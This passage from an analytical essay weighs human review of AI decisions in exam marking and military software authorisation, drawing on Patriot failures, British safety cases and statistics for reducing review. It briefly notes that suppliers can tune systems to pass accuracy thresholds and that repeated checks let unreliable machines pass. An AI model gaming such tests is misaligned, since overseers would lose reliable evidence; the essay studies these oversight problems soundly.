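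But the instruction treats automated evidence as only "a portion" of what is necessary. Software projects must still plan periodic, independent government cyber tests to validate the automated findings and explore routes an attacker might take. These tests are the closest the instruction comes to sampled review, though the paragraph sets no interval and does not call for random selection. Skilled testers will usually target whatever looks weakest, so their findings won't show how often the tools miss flaws unless the testers also examine a random sample of the releases that passed.

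The instruction covers early research and prototypes only once they move into acquisition or operational use, and organisations can ask for exceptions to any part of it.

### Where the time goes

Faster scanning helps only if scanning causes the delay, and Carroll argues that it mostly doesn't for a company seeking its first ATO. The longest waits come before anyone examines the software, while the program manager looks for an official with the right authority, applies for access to internal websites and tries to learn what the official expects. At least one program found officials with backlogs of more than a year. More than half of the 20 projects in the survey mentioned earlier lost time waiting for credentials or portal access.

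As an invented example, suppose approval takes 14 months: eight to find an official and learn the requirements, two for the assessment and four in the official's queue. An AI tool that made the assessment instant would save two months, or 14 percent. Gatekeeper may save more than that because a vendor can start before finding a sponsor, but it can't shorten the queue unless officials rely on its results.

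Officials also have reasons to be slow, because they answer for breaches and until recently nobody could hold them to account for delay. Congress changed this in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires deadlines, written reasons for delays, a quicker route of appeal and reports to Congress twice a year on approvals and refusals. Those reports could supply the baseline figures that Carroll could not find. They would show how quickly officials decide, but officials under pressure to meet deadlines may approve software too readily. Congress could check for this by also counting the serious flaws discovered after approval.

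Carroll argues for automation partly because few people understand new commercial software, current threats, the mission and the approval procedure all at once. An assessor who lacks some of that knowledge can complete the checklist without finding the real risks. Carroll proposes using AI red teams and training the existing staff to audit them. She accepts that this risks automation bias, but argues that assessors who tick boxes without understanding the technology are already making a similar mistake. That is plausible, but auditing an AI attacker also takes technical knowledge, so the same assessors may not be any better at it.

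Carroll, a Space Force major, drew on qualitative evidence from official documents, testimony, news reports and conversations with people who go through the process. She describes her breakdown of the time spent at each stage as illustrative, not statistical. People who agree to discuss a slow process may also have had worse experiences with it than most.

The evidence for the earlier claim that civilians died while fixes waited for an ATO is weaker still. It comes from a podcast interview with Bryon Kroger, a former intelligence officer whose company now helps government teams get software approved faster. Carroll names no incident or date, and in her conclusion she says only that civilians may have died. Nobody could test the claim without knowing which fix was waiting and whether it would have prevented the deaths. But the general danger is real, as an older, better-documented case described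 below shows.

Carroll is firm that the law rules out a vendor's AI issuing ATOs. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems, authority passes down to the authorising official, and contractors cannot accept the risk. It is less clear whether the law stops an official from approving a rule in advance and letting software apply it, which is roughly what a continuous ATO does for updates.

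### New models in 30 days, with fewer testers

The AI tools themselves will change quickly. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying them. He argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned models. In a speech that month, which Carroll quotes, he called barriers in approval and testing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

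There is a good security argument for this. Attackers can use a new model on the day of its release, and a defender with last year's model may miss flaws they find. Critics reply that 30 days is too short to learn how a model behaves in military use, and that its replacement may arrive before the tests finish. A newer model can be better overall but worse at a particular job, as happened with Sunkavalli's essay markers, whose severity shifted with each version.

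This dispute depends partly on whether the tests are ready beforehand. If a model finds all of 59 representative planted defects, the department can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such defects. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would require the model to find all of about 300. Running either set might take a day, but building one takes far longer, and the department would have to keep it secret so that suppliers couldn't train models on it. Finding out whether officials become careless when they use the new tool would also take more than 30 days.

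If a model failed its benchmarks on the 29th day, Instruction 8430.01 would require the organisation to hold it back. But the AI strategy also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and the instruction is departmental policy rather than law.

Meanwhile the department has fewer independent testers. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. The office oversees realistic testing of major weapons and other systems. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that an office that small might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly. Under Instruction 8430.01, the office is to adapt its testing policies to automation and make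 testers follow software throughout its development. Other organisations do most of the periodic cyber tests, so the cuts do not remove them, but they leave fewer people in a position to notice if those tests become a formality.

### Two kinds of Patriot failure

The Patriot air-defence system has killed friendly forces and failed to protect them, and human approval would have affected these two kinds of failure differently.

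On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery there had failed to track it. In a 1992 report, the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the system's clock. The clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. 0.1 has endless digits in binary, as a third does in decimal, and the computer cut it off after 24 bits. This made each tenth too short by about 0.000000095 seconds.

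The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar detected the missile, but the program then looked for it in the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and dropped the track.

The crew could not have seen this on their screens. A longer test run or a close analysis of the arithmetic could have revealed it, and automated tools do both well. But people had already found the problem. Israeli forces reported on 11 February that accuracy fell after hours of continuous use, and the Army released corrected software on 16 February. It reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock, but the Army had warned users about "very long" run times without telling them how long that was. The case is a well-documented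 precedent for Kroger's worry about fixes that arrive too late, though the delay here was in distributing the fix during a war and not in an ATO.

In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war. The first, in March, was a British Tornado, and both crew members died. The system had classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found the criteria for that class too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably also failed, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

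A person did decide to fire, but the crew had about a minute and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Ten days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. A Defense Science Board task force later criticised the largely automatic operating procedure, under which operators had been trained to trust the software.

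Better criteria or working identification equipment might have prevented the 2003 losses, so they were not purely failures of supervision. Unlike in 1991, though, the losses did not require the program to malfunction. It applied its criteria, and the people meant to catch a wrong result had neither the time nor the information to do so. A realistic exercise with friendly aircraft in the air might have revealed this problem, which no scan of the code would have found.

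The distinction matters for the American safety standard described earlier, which requires less analysis of software if a person can intervene. The Patriot crews could intervene in theory. An official approving such a system should therefore ask for evidence that crews stop wrong engagements in the time they will actually have.

### British safety cases

British defence policy relies more on argument than the American standard does. Defence Standard 00-056 requires the people responsible for a system to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The American standard also requires evidence, but specifies in more detail the analyses and tests needed at each level of risk.

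For the drone that might drop its cargo on a technician, a safety case would begin with a claim such as "the latch will not open while anyone is underneath". The argument would break this into three smaller claims: the program will not open the latch while the drone is on the ground, the sensor reliably detects the ground, and crews keep clear during an emergency release. A proof could support the first, measurements the second, and observed exercises the third. An AI tool's clean report on the code would support only part of the first, and a reader could see that the other two still needed evidence.

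Britain's Ministry of Defence applies similar thinking to AI. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but states that constant human supervision is not always appropriate. JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI added in November 2024, covers a system from planning to disposal and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. For security, however, the ministry replaced its accreditation process, roughly equivalent to the ATO, in 2023 with a policy called Secure by Design, which makes the teams that build and own a system responsible for its security throughout its life.

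Demanding evidence of safety can be very expensive if nobody arranged for it in advance. In 1995 Britain ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters, but the contract did not secure the access to software that British experts needed to show that the avionics were safe. The helicopters arrived from 2001 and could fly only in clear weather above 500 feet. The National Audit Office reported in 2008 that they had still not entered service. The episode was especially wasteful because the software may have been sound.

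A safety case can also be written and approved without anyone thinking hard about safety. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had also left many hazards open or unclassified, and the people who should have checked their work still signed it off.

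## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision

If trials showed that an AI system marked essays, or judged software, more accurately than people do, human review would tend to add errors. Anyone who still wanted it would need a reason other than accuracy. Regulators, universities and academics have offered several such reasons. Most support keeping people involved somewhere, but few support having a person check every judgement.

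### Someone must answer for the decision

Supporters of review argue that a person must make or approve each decision, because someone should have to explain a harmful decision, put it right and accept the consequences, and a machine cannot. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from the English awarding organisation NCFE, follows this reasoning by holding assessors who use AI fully accountable for the marks and requiring them to review every submission in full. For military software, the law already requires a government official to accept the risk.

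The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Accountability requires a named person with power over the system, but that person need not read each essay. The head of an exam board can answer for millions of marks on scripts she has never seen because she controls who marks them, how the markers are trained and what happens when they make mistakes. She could answer for a machine in the same way.

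Requiring a human decision can do harm if the person named as responsible has little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Early headlines blamed human error for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators had made a serious mistake by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

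Elish finds the same problem in the certification of aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it before the accidents became widely known. A reviewer is more likely to be blamed when a failure makes the news at once and the reviewer nominally had a chance to prevent it. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone,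 but Uber had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking and given her a monitoring job that people do badly.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often the wrong person takes the blame. She also studied public attitudes in America, not legal liability. Her argument counts against review only where the reviewer lacks time, information or authority. It is fair to hold an assessor responsible for the marks if they can read every essay and change any mark, but not to hold an authorising official responsible for a decision made with only a few minutes for each security control.

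Human review can also hide who chose the system. If thousands of marks are wrong and each has an assessor's name on it, an inquiry may never reach the manager who bought the software and decided how long assessors could spend on each essay. City & Guilds, another awarding organisation, warns that learners may no longer know who is appraising their work. Better records would largely solve this. An organisation could publish the name of whoever approved the system and the evidence they relied on.

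### Reasons and reconsideration

Bauckham told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, according to Sky News. In his article on AI marking, he treats the right to challenge a mark as a basic principle of public trust. He argues that AI marks are much harder to explain or contest because even expert designers cannot easily say why a model gave the mark it did.

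This assumes that human markers explain themselves well, but often they don't. One assessor mentioned earlier wrote the same comment beside three different marks. University students in England and Wales usually cannot contest a poor explanation. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which hears their complaints, normally treats the adequacy of feedback as a matter of academic judgement, on which it cannot rule (Dickinson, 2025, *Academic judgement?*).

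AI can also write feedback that looks as good as a human marker's. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* comes from a Cambridge-led project that tested the same three models at the same three universities as Corsi and colleagues. Staff and students in its focus groups found it hard to tell AI feedback from human feedback of the same length. But plausible feedback may leave out what produced the mark, and Williamson warns that technical methods for explaining such models can also mislead.

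It may be impossible to explain how a language model arrived at a mark of 58, but an examiner who reads the essay can explain why it deserves 58. A student who appealed would then get reasons and a reconsideration from a person, even if no person had checked the other candidates' marks. The argument therefore supports human review on appeal, but not human review of every mark.

Such appeals would need new rules. In England a reviewing examiner can change an exam mark only to correct an error, such as an unreasonable exercise of academic judgement. That test makes little sense if no person exercised judgement the first time. An exam board could instead have an examiner mark the script again without seeing the AI's mark, if it still had enough trained examiners.

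### Trust in human marking

Bauckham's broadest argument is that a qualification has value only if students, universities and employers trust it. He describes an implied social contract, in which students sit standardised tests on the promise that others will respect the results. Students also expect trained examiners to judge their work. In his view, even a "technically perfect" marking system would fail if people did not understand it or know who was responsible for its mistakes.

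Ofqual's polling gives this some support. YouGov questioned members of the public, parents, students, school staff, universities and employers online in November and December 2025 for Ofqual's *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2026). Of those asked about GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16, 79 percent agreed that they "are a trusted qualification", but only 46 percent agreed that "the marking of GCSEs is accurate". Among head teachers, the figures were 85 percent and 39 percent. Belief in accurate marking therefore cannot be the only source of trust. People might also trust GCSEs because humans mark them, but it might equally be because GCSEs are familiar or have no alternative.

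Most people in Britain dislike AI marking when pollsters ask about it directly. Tes' *Most adults are against teachers using AI to mark coursework* (July 2025) describes a YouGov survey for Cambridge University Press and Assessment, which asked 2,221 UK adults whether various uses of AI were acceptable. According to Schools Week's *Public divided over AI use in schools*, 62 percent opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework and 27 percent supported it. Opposition was higher among women (67 percent) than men (57 percent). Tes also reported that in an earlier YouGov survey for Ofqual, 26 percent would be happy for AI to mark GCSE and A-level exams, while six in ten teachers would not.

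Yes-or-no questions don't show the conditions people would attach to AI grading. LearnLoop, a company that sells AI grading, asked 115 students at the University of California, Berkeley, whether they were comfortable with AI in grading. About 22 percent said yes and 21 percent said no. The other 57 percent would accept it only under conditions such as a teacher still reviewing the work or the AI grading at least as well as a human. The sample is small and the results are preliminary, but the large share of conditional answers suggests that the British polls may overstate outright opposition.

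In the National Parents Union's *National Parent Poll* (2026), 84 percent of parents said K–12 schools should disclose whether and how staff use AI, including for grading. The poll surveyed 1,527 parents of American public-school pupils between 28 May and 1 June. Parents who want disclosure may either accept or reject AI marks.

Participants in OpRaise's focus groups tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human markers, but were less willing to accept differences between AI systems. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. None of the survey questions described here required people to choose between an AI mark and a less accurate human one, the choice that would test Bauckham's argument.

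People will not necessarily come to accept AI marking as it improves. In a June 2025 poll of 1,005 American adults, 49 percent supported teachers using AI to prepare lesson plans, down from 62 percent a year earlier (Education Week, 2025).

The argument from public trust supports human review only if the review is as careful as the public believes. If people trust a mark because they think an examiner read the essay carefully, a reviewer who approves the mark after a glance preserves that trust by misleading them.

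The same problem affects universities that promise human marking. Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers* describes the University of Leicester's view that an implicit contract guarantees assessment by "trained, human experts". The article calls such commitments hypocritical, given how universities pay and treat their staff. The commitment can still be right, but students benefit only if markers have time to honour it. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of a lecturer with 50 essays of 1,500 words, each needing 200 words of feedback, who has to read 75,000 words and write 10,000. Sarpong, in *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, argues that academics cannot stay rigorous through such a workload and would mark more consistently by checking and refining AI drafts. This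 would work only if they corrected the drafts, which people in the experiments described earlier often failed to do.

A university could avoid breaking its promise by telling applicants about AI marking before they enrol. But even accurate AI marking would not replace the contact that OpRaise's participants valued in assessment, through which students feel that someone has noticed their work and academics learn how their students think. This is a good reason for a tutor to read coursework, but it hardly applies to a national exam, where the marker is a stranger.

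### One fault repeated in every case

Different examiners make different mistakes, but a faulty AI system can make the same mistake on every essay it marks. Bauckham worries that such a fault could go unnoticed because people can't see how the system works. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue more generally in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rule does limited harm when one decision-maker uses it, but repeatedly shuts out the same people when everyone does.

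A marker that is more accurate on single essays can produce less accurate degrees if it repeats the same error. Suppose a student's degree depends on nine essays, and human markers are typically 6 marks out, in random directions. Their errors partly cancel, so her average is typically 6/√9 = 2 marks out. A machine's random error is typically only 3 marks, but it also takes 3 marks off every essay written in her style. Its typical error on one essay is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 marks, which is still smaller than a human marker's. Over nine essays, its random error shrinks to 1 mark but the 3-mark deduction remains, so her average is typically √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 marks out.

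Human errors are not fully independent either, since examiners may share a dislike of informal writing. Using several AI models may not restore the variety of judgement found among human markers, because the three models OpRaise tested agreed much more closely with one another (kappa above 0.74 for each pair) than with human markers.

The argument assumes that a person checking each essay would find the fault, but a small, consistent penalty shows up only when someone compares many essays. Once an exam board has found such a fault, it can correct it for everyone at once, as Massachusetts did. It cannot do that with thousands of unrelated human mistakes. The danger of repeated errors is therefore a good reason to review a sample of essays and to use independent human marks alongside the machine's.

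### The courts and academic judgement

The OIA cannot rule on academic judgement because the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes such complaints. Dickinson also cites *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), in which the Court of Appeal treated the question of what mark a student should receive as unsuitable for courts.

Dickinson argued in Wonkhe in October 2026 that universities could lose this protection by using AI to mark. The OIA applies it to matters on which "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". If a lecturer merely approves a machine's mark, perhaps no expert has formed an opinion. The OIA can investigate who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact. In a case it published in July 2025, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's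 account more weight than an AI-detection tool, but a marker who had used AI officially would have to give a different account.

Dickinson's argument probably overstates what universities would lose. Courts defer to markers partly because of their expertise, but also because judges lack it. A judge is no better able to choose between a 58 and a 62 if a machine proposed the 58. If a challenge succeeded, the court would probably send the essay back to an academic for a fresh mark rather than set one itself. There appears to be no reported ruling on this.

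Human marking could weaken that deference too. In a comment on Dickinson's earlier article, David Palfreyman, who has written on the legal status of academic judgement, recalled an English case about a criminal law exam in which the judge learned that a series of markers had given the same paper marks ranging from a fail to a first. Low-cost AI marking could make such inconsistencies easier to find, even at a university where people do all the official marking.

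Guidance published by Times Higher Education makes human assessors fully responsible for AI-assisted marks and rules out any challenge to their academic judgement. A university can defend that combination only if the assessor actually judged the essay. Notes the assessor made before seeing the AI's mark would be good evidence of that.

### An accurate mark that nobody can explain

Suppose a machine gives an essay 58, just below the 60 a student needs. In blind trials, its marks have typically differed from the consensus of a large panel by 3 points, compared with 5 for a single examiner. Nobody can explain why it gave 58. The student appeals, and an examiner who has not seen the machine's mark gives 62.

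Replacing machine marks with examiners' marks would make results less accurate on average. If the two errors are independent and neither marker is biased, the most accurate combination weights each mark by the inverse of its squared error. The machine's mark gets a weight of 1/9 and the examiner's 1/25, or about 74 and 26 percent of the total. The combined mark is 59.1, so the student still falls short.

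But nothing in the formula explains why her essay falls short. The only reasons anyone can offer are the examiner's, and they support a pass. A panel of two or three more examiners could discuss those reasons, and would also make the result more accurate. A board could afford this for the few appeals in which the marks fall on different sides of a grade boundary.

So the mark of 58 could take effect without a person approving it first, provided the board can hear an appeal before the student loses her place. The machine's accuracy is a good reason to let it mark first, but there is still a duty to give her reasons.

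### An urgent fix while the official is away

Suppose an air-defence radar loses track of missiles after many hours of use, as the Patriot did at Dhahran. Engineers have written a fix, and it passes every automated check. The authorising official cannot be reached for 12 hours, during which there is a 0.5 percent chance of an attack that could be stopped only with the corrected radar.

In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, a release that passed the checker had a 0.2 percent chance of a critical defect. At that rate, if a defect would kill as many people as the attack, installing the fix at once is safer than waiting. But the engineers worked in a hurry, which may have made defects more likely. In the version of the example where 10 percent of releases were defective, a release that passed had a 1.2 percent chance of a critical defect, so waiting would be safer. Passing the checks does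 not show which figure applies, so someone has to consider how the engineers made the fix and what the unit is facing.

This supports requiring a human decision, but it doesn't require waiting for one particular person. The armed forces could appoint a second authorising official for emergencies. An official could also approve, and answer for, a narrow rule that allows certain fixes to be installed if they pass the checks and the crew can restore the old version within minutes. If AI wrote the fix, however, the Pentagon's rule on critical functions would still require a person to approve the change.

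If neither arrangement exists, the unit may have to find a temporary measure, such as restarting the radar every few hours. Blaming the absent official for a death, or a junior officer for installing the fix without authority, would make that person a moral crumple zone, because the people who left the unit without a deputy had more control over the outcome.

### From classrooms to defence

Appeals protect students because an exam board can change a mark. An appeal is too late for a crew that faulty software has killed, so crews must be protected before anyone uses the software. Soldiers also seldom see the approval and have no obvious way to contest it. The closest equivalent to an appeal is the American rule that a representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high safety risk.

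The reasons for a safety judgement still matter in defence, but mostly to the people deciding whether to use the software. A green check mark doesn't show what the tool checked, which an official needs to know, or where the software might fail, which a commander needs to know.

Bauckham's argument about trust applies poorly to military software. A qualification loses value when employers stop believing in it, but public opinion doesn't affect how well a radar tracks missiles. The crew's trust matters more, and too much of it can be fatal, as it was in the Patriot incidents of 2003. The value of contact between students and teachers, and the courts' deference to academics, have no real military counterpart.

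A repeated fault is more dangerous in defence because an enemy who discovers a kind of flaw that an approval tool misses can search for it in every system the tool has approved. Delay is also more dangerous because an armed force cannot choose when the enemy attacks, whereas an exam board knows the date of results day and can hire enough markers to meet it.

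## How long human review should last

When a machine is new, nobody knows how often it is wrong, so it makes sense for people to check everything it does. If its error rate later falls below the break-even point worked out earlier, reviewers add more errors than they remove. An organisation therefore needs a rule for reducing review, written before any results come in, while nobody knows which version of the rule the machine would meet.

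### Four rules

The simplest rule is a fixed date. A state might announce that people will check every machine-marked essay for two years and then stop. The testing company then knows how many markers to hire, and review cannot continue merely because nobody is responsible for ending it. But review would end even if the machine was still making serious errors. A date works better as the day when permission for lighter review expires unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. An authorization to operate (ATO) already works roughly like this, since it usually lapses after one to three years.

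Under a performance threshold, full review ends when the machine's measured error rate is low enough. This ties the decision to accuracy, but suppliers can tune their systems to pass the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that developers have already adjusted to pass. For example, a security checker that flags every release would pass a test that counted only missed defects, but it would be useless. A threshold therefore has to cover false alarms as well as misses, measured on cases the supplier has never seen.

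Gradual reduction replaces full review with sampling in steps, perhaps from every essay to a quarter and then a tenth. The organisation continues to collect evidence after each step and can go back. The danger is that the sample keeps shrinking, because each cut saves money at once and any harm appears later. Suppose people check a random share s of cases and a new fault appears. There is a 95 percent chance that they will have seen an example by the time the fault has spoiled about 3/s cases. That is 30 wrong marks with a 10 percent sample and 300 with a 1 percent sample, however common the fault is. If reviewers recognise only 60 percent of the errors they see, the figure for the 1 percent sample rises to about 500.

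Under permanent review, people keep checking the machine's judgements on listed systems, regardless of its record. This suits systems in which one error could be catastrophic and no test can show that errors are rare enough. Its main failure is that lists go out of date. A supply program may be harmless when officials draw up the list and dangerous a year later, after someone connects it to an ammunition store. Permanent review of a machine that hardly ever errs can also lead to the inattention described earlier.

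### Defining an error

Errors are fairly easy to define for security controls. The tool has made one if it passed a control that an assessor finds does not work. Errors in essay marking are harder to define because careful examiners disagree. The best French marking engine gave a third of essays a different level from the agreed one, and single raters did slightly worse. If every such difference counted as an error, both the engine and a single rater would rarely mark ten essays without one.

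An exam board could count only serious errors. On a six-point scale, these might be marks at least two points from the mark that three examiners agree on without seeing the machine's. The board should also measure how often a single examiner makes serious errors. A machine that makes them on 1 percent of essays is better than an examiner who makes them on 3 percent, but worse than one who makes them on 0.3 percent. Near a pass mark, one point can decide the result, so the board would need to count wrong passes and fails separately.

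### What a run of clean cases shows

Suppose a machine gets a share p of its judgements wrong. The chance that n independent judgements are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that n clean cases leave plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works well when n is above 30. If reviewers find no errors in 300 essays, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, and 3,000 essays without an error lower that limit to 0.1 percent.

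A short run of clean cases is weak evidence that a system is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses a rule that gives an AI agent more independence after ten clean approvals. Ten clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 25.9 percent. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh action fails is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent.

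Demanding a perfect record also rejects many good machines. A machine with a serious error rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 essays cleanly. A larger test can allow some errors and still support a rate below 1 percent:

| Essays checked | Serious errors allowed | Chance that a machine with a 0.5 percent error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 475 | 1 | 31% |
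| 1,060 | 5 | 56% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

In every row, a machine whose true rate is 1 percent has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the same trade-off. One plan tested vehicles for 157 days and allowed 11 failures, and another tested them for 252 days and allowed 19. The risk of accepting an unreliable system was about 13 percent under both plans, but the longer test cut the risk of rejecting a good one from 14 to 6 percent.

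These calculations need the machine's own error rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a record built up under review shows how often the system fails with review, but the operator needs to know how often it fails without it. An exam board should therefore count errors in the machine's original marks, including those that examiners later corrected.

The cases must also be independent and typical of future ones. Three hundred answers to one essay question are weak evidence of how well the AI will mark the next question. Even a 1 percent rate of serious errors would produce 7,500 of them across 750,000 essays, as in Massachusetts.

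### Checking results as they arrive

An exam board may prefer to check the results every week instead of waiting for 3,000 essays, but repeated checks can let an unreliable machine pass. Suppose the board restarts its count after each serious error and ends full review after 300 essays in a row without one. A machine with a 1 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting the first 300 right, but on average it will reach a run of 300 after about 1,900 essays. A machine with a 2 percent error rate will need about 21,000 on average. A large state marks far more essays than that in a year, so both machines would probably pass.

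Sequential testing allows frequent checks without this problem, because it keeps the bad results in the count. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. The board chooses an acceptable error rate, say 0.5 percent, and an unacceptable one, say 2 percent. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- each serious error adds ln(0.02/0.005), or 1.386
- each clean essay adds ln(0.98/0.995), or −0.0152

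The board reduces review if the score falls to −2.94, rejects the machine if it rises to 2.94, and continues the review between those limits. The limits are the logarithms of 1/19 and 19, which keep the risk of each kind of wrong decision to about 5 percent. A machine passes after 194 essays without a serious error, and each serious error adds about 91 more. For a machine with a 0.5 percent error rate, the test needs about 320 essays on average, compared with roughly 530 for a test of fixed size with the same risks. The 194 essays without a serious error are evidence for a rate of 0.5 percent over one of 2 percent, but they do not show that the rate is below 1 percent.

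### Groups with few cases

A large random sample may contain very few essays from a small group. If recent arrivals in the country write 2 percent of the essays, a sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of theirs. Even if the machine makes no serious errors in marking those 60, its serious error rate for the group could be nearly 5 percent. To support a rate below 1 percent, reviewers would need to check 300 of the group's essays and find no serious marking errors.

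The board then has to adjust the overall error rate, because it has deliberately sampled more essays from the small group than the group's share of all essays. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the usual correction, which weights each class of case by how often it occurs in real use. Suppose the small group writes 2 percent of all essays, and the board finds 15 serious errors in 300 of its essays (5 percent) and 27 in 2,700 others (1 percent). The raw rate is 42 in 3,000, or 1.4 percent. The weighted rate is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 1, or about 1.1 percent. This average looks acceptable even though the small group's error rate is five times that of everyone else.

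Testing many groups also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If the machine's true error rate is 1 percent in each of 20 groups, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one group will show no errors in 300 essays. Some groups will also be too small to supply 300 essays in a year. A board can pool several years if the machine has not changed, or keep reading all of the group's essays, which takes little work because there are so few. Military software has rare groups too, such as programs in an old language that few tools handle well.

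### Software that no test can clear

The 3/n rule also shows the limits of testing very dangerous software. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that this is not unreasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But supporting a claim that software meets this requirement by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

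Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

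Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to test a system whose permitted chance of failure was one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A reliable estimate would need more than one failure, but testers could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

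Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the work enough. Butler and Finelli used data on how six programs improved as programmers removed bugs to project how long each would take to become reliable enough. Finding the last bug alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

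Systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait drops to about 16 months. They warned that slow systems usually take much longer per test, and that someone must also work out whether each answer was right. The exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

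Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had since let engineers run far more simulated tests, but thought their basic message still held. After billions of simulated runs, the main doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

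Proof and testing can support each other, within limits. Suppose engineers have verified a program and are 90 percent confident that it has no faults. If any remaining fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 uses, then 3,000 uses without a failure raise that confidence to over 99 percent. If it would cause a failure only once in a billion uses, the same 3,000 uses leave their confidence at about 90 percent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) develops cautious versions of this calculation, in which confidence that the software is fault-free can still grow as it runs without failing. The result still depends on how much confidence the engineers could justify at the start.

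Human review cannot fill the gap, because nobody can show that a reviewer would leave only one fatal fault per billion hours either. It is more practical to design the whole system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed separate safeguards. An authorising official can also ask for separate safeguards, or restrict where the software runs. This is a better reason to keep a person in the decision than the hope that they will find every bug.

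### When the count should start again

A machine's clean record comes from one version of it doing one task for one population. If any of these changes, the record may no longer apply.

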